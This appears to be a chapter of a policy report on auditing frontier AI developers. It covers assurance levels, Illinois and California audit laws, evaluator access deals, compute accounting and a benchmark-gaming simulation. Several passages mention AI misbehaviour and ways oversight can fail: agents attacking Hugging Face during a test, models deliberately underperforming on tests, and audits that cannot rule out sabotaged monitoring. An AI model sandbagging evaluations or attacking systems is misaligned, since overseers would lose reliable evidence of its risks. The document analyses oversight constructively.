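| What the auditor checks | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the framework | Did the company run the test and respect the limit? | The framework, the test results and the record of who approved the release |
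| Internal controls | Would the company notice if someone skipped the test? | Interviews with staff, logs, security procedures and records of past incidents |
| Safety of the model | How much damage could the model do? | The model itself, including a version without safeguards, and computing power for tests |

A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. If it set the limit too high, it could follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Its current model may also be harmless only because it is bad at hacking, while the company's controls are too weak for the next model.

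Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to assess the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company's overall risk. This can happen in four ways:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while the company uses a riskier model internally.
- The company changes the product after the audit, for example by letting it browse the web or by relaxing a filter.
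- Each part is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of actions.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models they ran on was unreleased. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

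### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
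| AAL-2, moderate | Months; several systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's test results are genuine, and it followed its own rule for this release | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
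| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything she can't test from outside. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit.

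At AAL-2, an auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but she sees only samples. Suppose a company uses AI systems for 200 internal purposes, and she picks 20 at random. If 40 of the 200 break the company's safety rules, the chance that she misses all of them is under 1%. If only four do, the chance is about 65%. An audit at this level is therefore good at finding widespread carelessness but will often miss a few hidden violations. If the company picks the sample, the audit may miss even widespread carelessness.

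The costs are small for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

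Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work and influence if audits became standard. This is a reason to treat the cost estimates with caution. The levels are still useful because they state what each kind of audit cannot show.

### Access by agreement

Most outside assessments use only public information and public products. Developers that open their records usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under such a contract, the developer can strongly influence what the evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

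In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. They examined an 18-day period and agreed not to pursue certain questions. These limits may have been a condition of getting any access, and a narrow investigation can finish sooner. But an 18-day period can't include both the attack on Hugging Face in July and the incidents in May that became known later. The lack of findings on the excluded questions also isn't evidence that nothing was wrong.

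METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since rivals could copy what sped up one laboratory's research if they had a detailed account of it. But the redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's estimate.

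The access was still valuable. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders with only that report could not have known. METR could publish its criticism, but Anthropic could decline to invite it back, and no American law would require the company to let in anyone else.

### Illinois's yearly audit

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will make Illinois the first state to require audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

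The company must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have proven competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must state in a report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

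Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. The publication deadline matters because some New York City employers paid for bias audits of their hiring software and then declined to post them. A developer in Illinois that declined to publish its audit would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

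These penalties are low for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for skipping the first audit is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A company with something to hide might prefer to pay the penalty, although that would attract the attorney general's attention.

The requirements Levi and colleagues describe don't include a minimum level of access for auditors. One auditor could read documents for three weeks while another spent six months rerunning safety tests, and both could report that a developer had substantially complied. Readers would have to work out from the redacted report how much each auditor had seen. Illinois could make this easier by requiring auditors to state their level of assurance in every report.

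### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 addresses how to identify competent auditors, and AB 1405 regulates their conduct.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking into account faults such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

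A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include its findings about particular companies.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's having had an audit under a standard identified by the agency is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is a sensible balance, because the audit can help the company's case but is not a complete defence.

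AB 1405 is stricter. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

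Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but under the final version they could apparently ask for a job as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period in both directions. The Legislature should probably have kept the one in the draft, because an auditor who hopes for a much better-paid job at a laboratory has a reason to be lenient even before anyone has mentioned the job.

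The register covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 requires no audits, so the register may at first matter most for the child-safety audits that chatbot companies must have by January 2029. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not count as a covered audit unless a state law made it necessary.

### Evaluators assigned by the state

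California's Assembly Bill 1 would have the state, not the company, choose the evaluator. Large frontier developers would also have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. Newsweek reports that the state's emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The state could therefore act immediately on an evaluator's warning, whereas an auditor in Illinois can only make recommendations.

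In the experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, assigning auditors randomly was one of the changes that together led them to report far more honestly. Those auditors visited a factory three times a year, whereas the evaluators under AB 1 would work inside a company. They would learn how it operates and could notice problems early, but they might also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

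A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the figures. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive, because it would also let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research.

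Verified figures on computing power would help an auditor find training runs that a company had not disclosed. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could run for a total of 72 million hours in a 30-day month. It accounts for 66 million hours, which leaves 6 million unexplained. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the missing hours could have supplied:

6,000,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

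That is just enough to train a model above AB 1's proposed threshold of 10^25. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but the auditor would know what to ask about. Without the monthly figures, she might not suspect that anything was missing.

### Finding enough auditors

Demand for AI auditors could soon exceed supply. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. As with the officials who read incident reports, expertise is likely to be scarcer than money. If ten frontier developers each needed ten auditors for half the year, 50 full-time staff could do the work, but they would need to recognize, for example, when a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

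Not every member of an audit team needs that skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists in security or biology. Accountancy firms already know how to test internal controls, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements. But an accountancy firm without technical partners would be a poor choice to audit a frontier developer, because it could confirm that a safety committee had met and approved a model without being able to judge whether the committee was right.

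Illinois developers will also have to choose auditors before they can see how well California's system separates good ones from bad. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, while California has until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for its verification organisations and until 2029 to open its register.

### Auditing without a settled standard

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both of California's auditing laws. It argued that the state would be creating its own auditing and standards system while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

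The objection has more force when an auditor must say whether a model is safe enough, because she needs an international standard to do so. She can check without one whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether a published result is genuine. Generally accepted auditing standards, which Illinois requires, cover how to collect evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but they don't set a limit on how good at hacking a model can be and still be released. SB 813 partly answers the objection by directing the agency to consider existing standards, align its own with them where practicable and revise its own regularly.

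Settling on a standard also creates a risk that developers will learn to score well on the test without making a better product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a computer simulation of the AI market. The simulation models benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, rather than audits, but the incentives are similar.

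The simulation had six developers, an organisation that ran the benchmarks, a regulator, investors, news media and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, the developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product work. Language models made the institutions' strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. Each model had a level of ability in six areas, including coding and safety. Benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did, and at times gave communication and safety less.

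A simpler version with only two abilities shows why this matters:

benchmark score = 0.8 × coding + 0.2 × safety

customer satisfaction = 0.5 × coding + 0.5 × safety

Suppose a model scores 80 on coding and 60 on safety, and its developer has the resources to raise one of those scores by 10 points.

| | Benchmark score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 76 | 70 | 6 |
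| After improving coding | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| After improving safety | 78 | 75 | 3 |

Customers gain the same amount either way, but the developer's score rises four times as much if it works on coding. In the simulation, developers did not know the exact weights, but they could learn from their scores which investments raised them most. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction can therefore grow even if no developer tries to cheat.

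Dave and colleagues then compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weights the developers could not see. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities they rewarded. In the simple example, if a private test gave coding 90% of the weight, the original model would score 78 instead of 76, and the gap would grow from 6 to 8.

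The simulation can't show how real companies behave, and Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses. They also built in the mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs, so the gap itself is not a finding. The useful result is that keeping a test secret helps only if the test measures the right things. This suggests that auditors should keep the exact test questions from developers but let outside experts review what the tests cover.

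### Trade secrets and security

Each extra person with access to a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers may also fear that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another.

Companies in other industries have ways to manage such risks. A company considering buying another may have a separate team read the target's confidential documents in a closed room, and keep that team away from decisions where the knowledge would give the buyer an unfair advantage. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among several people. An even better option would be software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and hides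 the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

An AAL-1 audit exposes much less, because the auditor mainly sends the model questions and reads its answers. The security objection is therefore a good reason to introduce the highest levels slowly but a weak reason to oppose basic audits.

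Another problem, illustrated by Anthropic's redactions, is how much of an audit report to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, should get the full report, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. A regulator with both versions could check whether the company had removed secrets or findings that were merely embarrassing.

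### Who chooses and who pays

An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor the company pays. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators can resist this pressure, but the public can't see what others have left out to keep a company's goodwill.

SB 813, like the EU's rules for platform audits, bans payments that depend on the result, but both still let a company replace auditors it finds too strict. Illinois also has developers hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits.

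Illinois can already charge large frontier developers fees, divided among them, to cover the cost of running the law. With new legislation, the state could use such fees to pay auditors that it assigns to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A compulsory audit also needs a rule for companies that withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. The company would then gain less by hiding a problem, because readers would see that the auditor could not give it a clean report.

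### Audits that certify paperwork

An Illinois audit can check only whether a developer followed its own framework and the rest of the act, a limit it shares with the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 20 dangerous abilities and skips one test, while another promises only to "consider" dangerous abilities and holds a meeting about them. The first developer's audit report would list a deviation, while the second's might list none.

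Checking paperwork is still worthwhile. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have quickly determined whether the company had assigned the missing risk tiers internally.

To judge safety as well, the auditor has to test the model. At AAL-2 she would rerun some of the company's tests, try to defeat its safeguards and confirm that the model she examined was the one customers were using. Illinois requires auditors to have the expertise for this work, so it could reasonably require them to do it.
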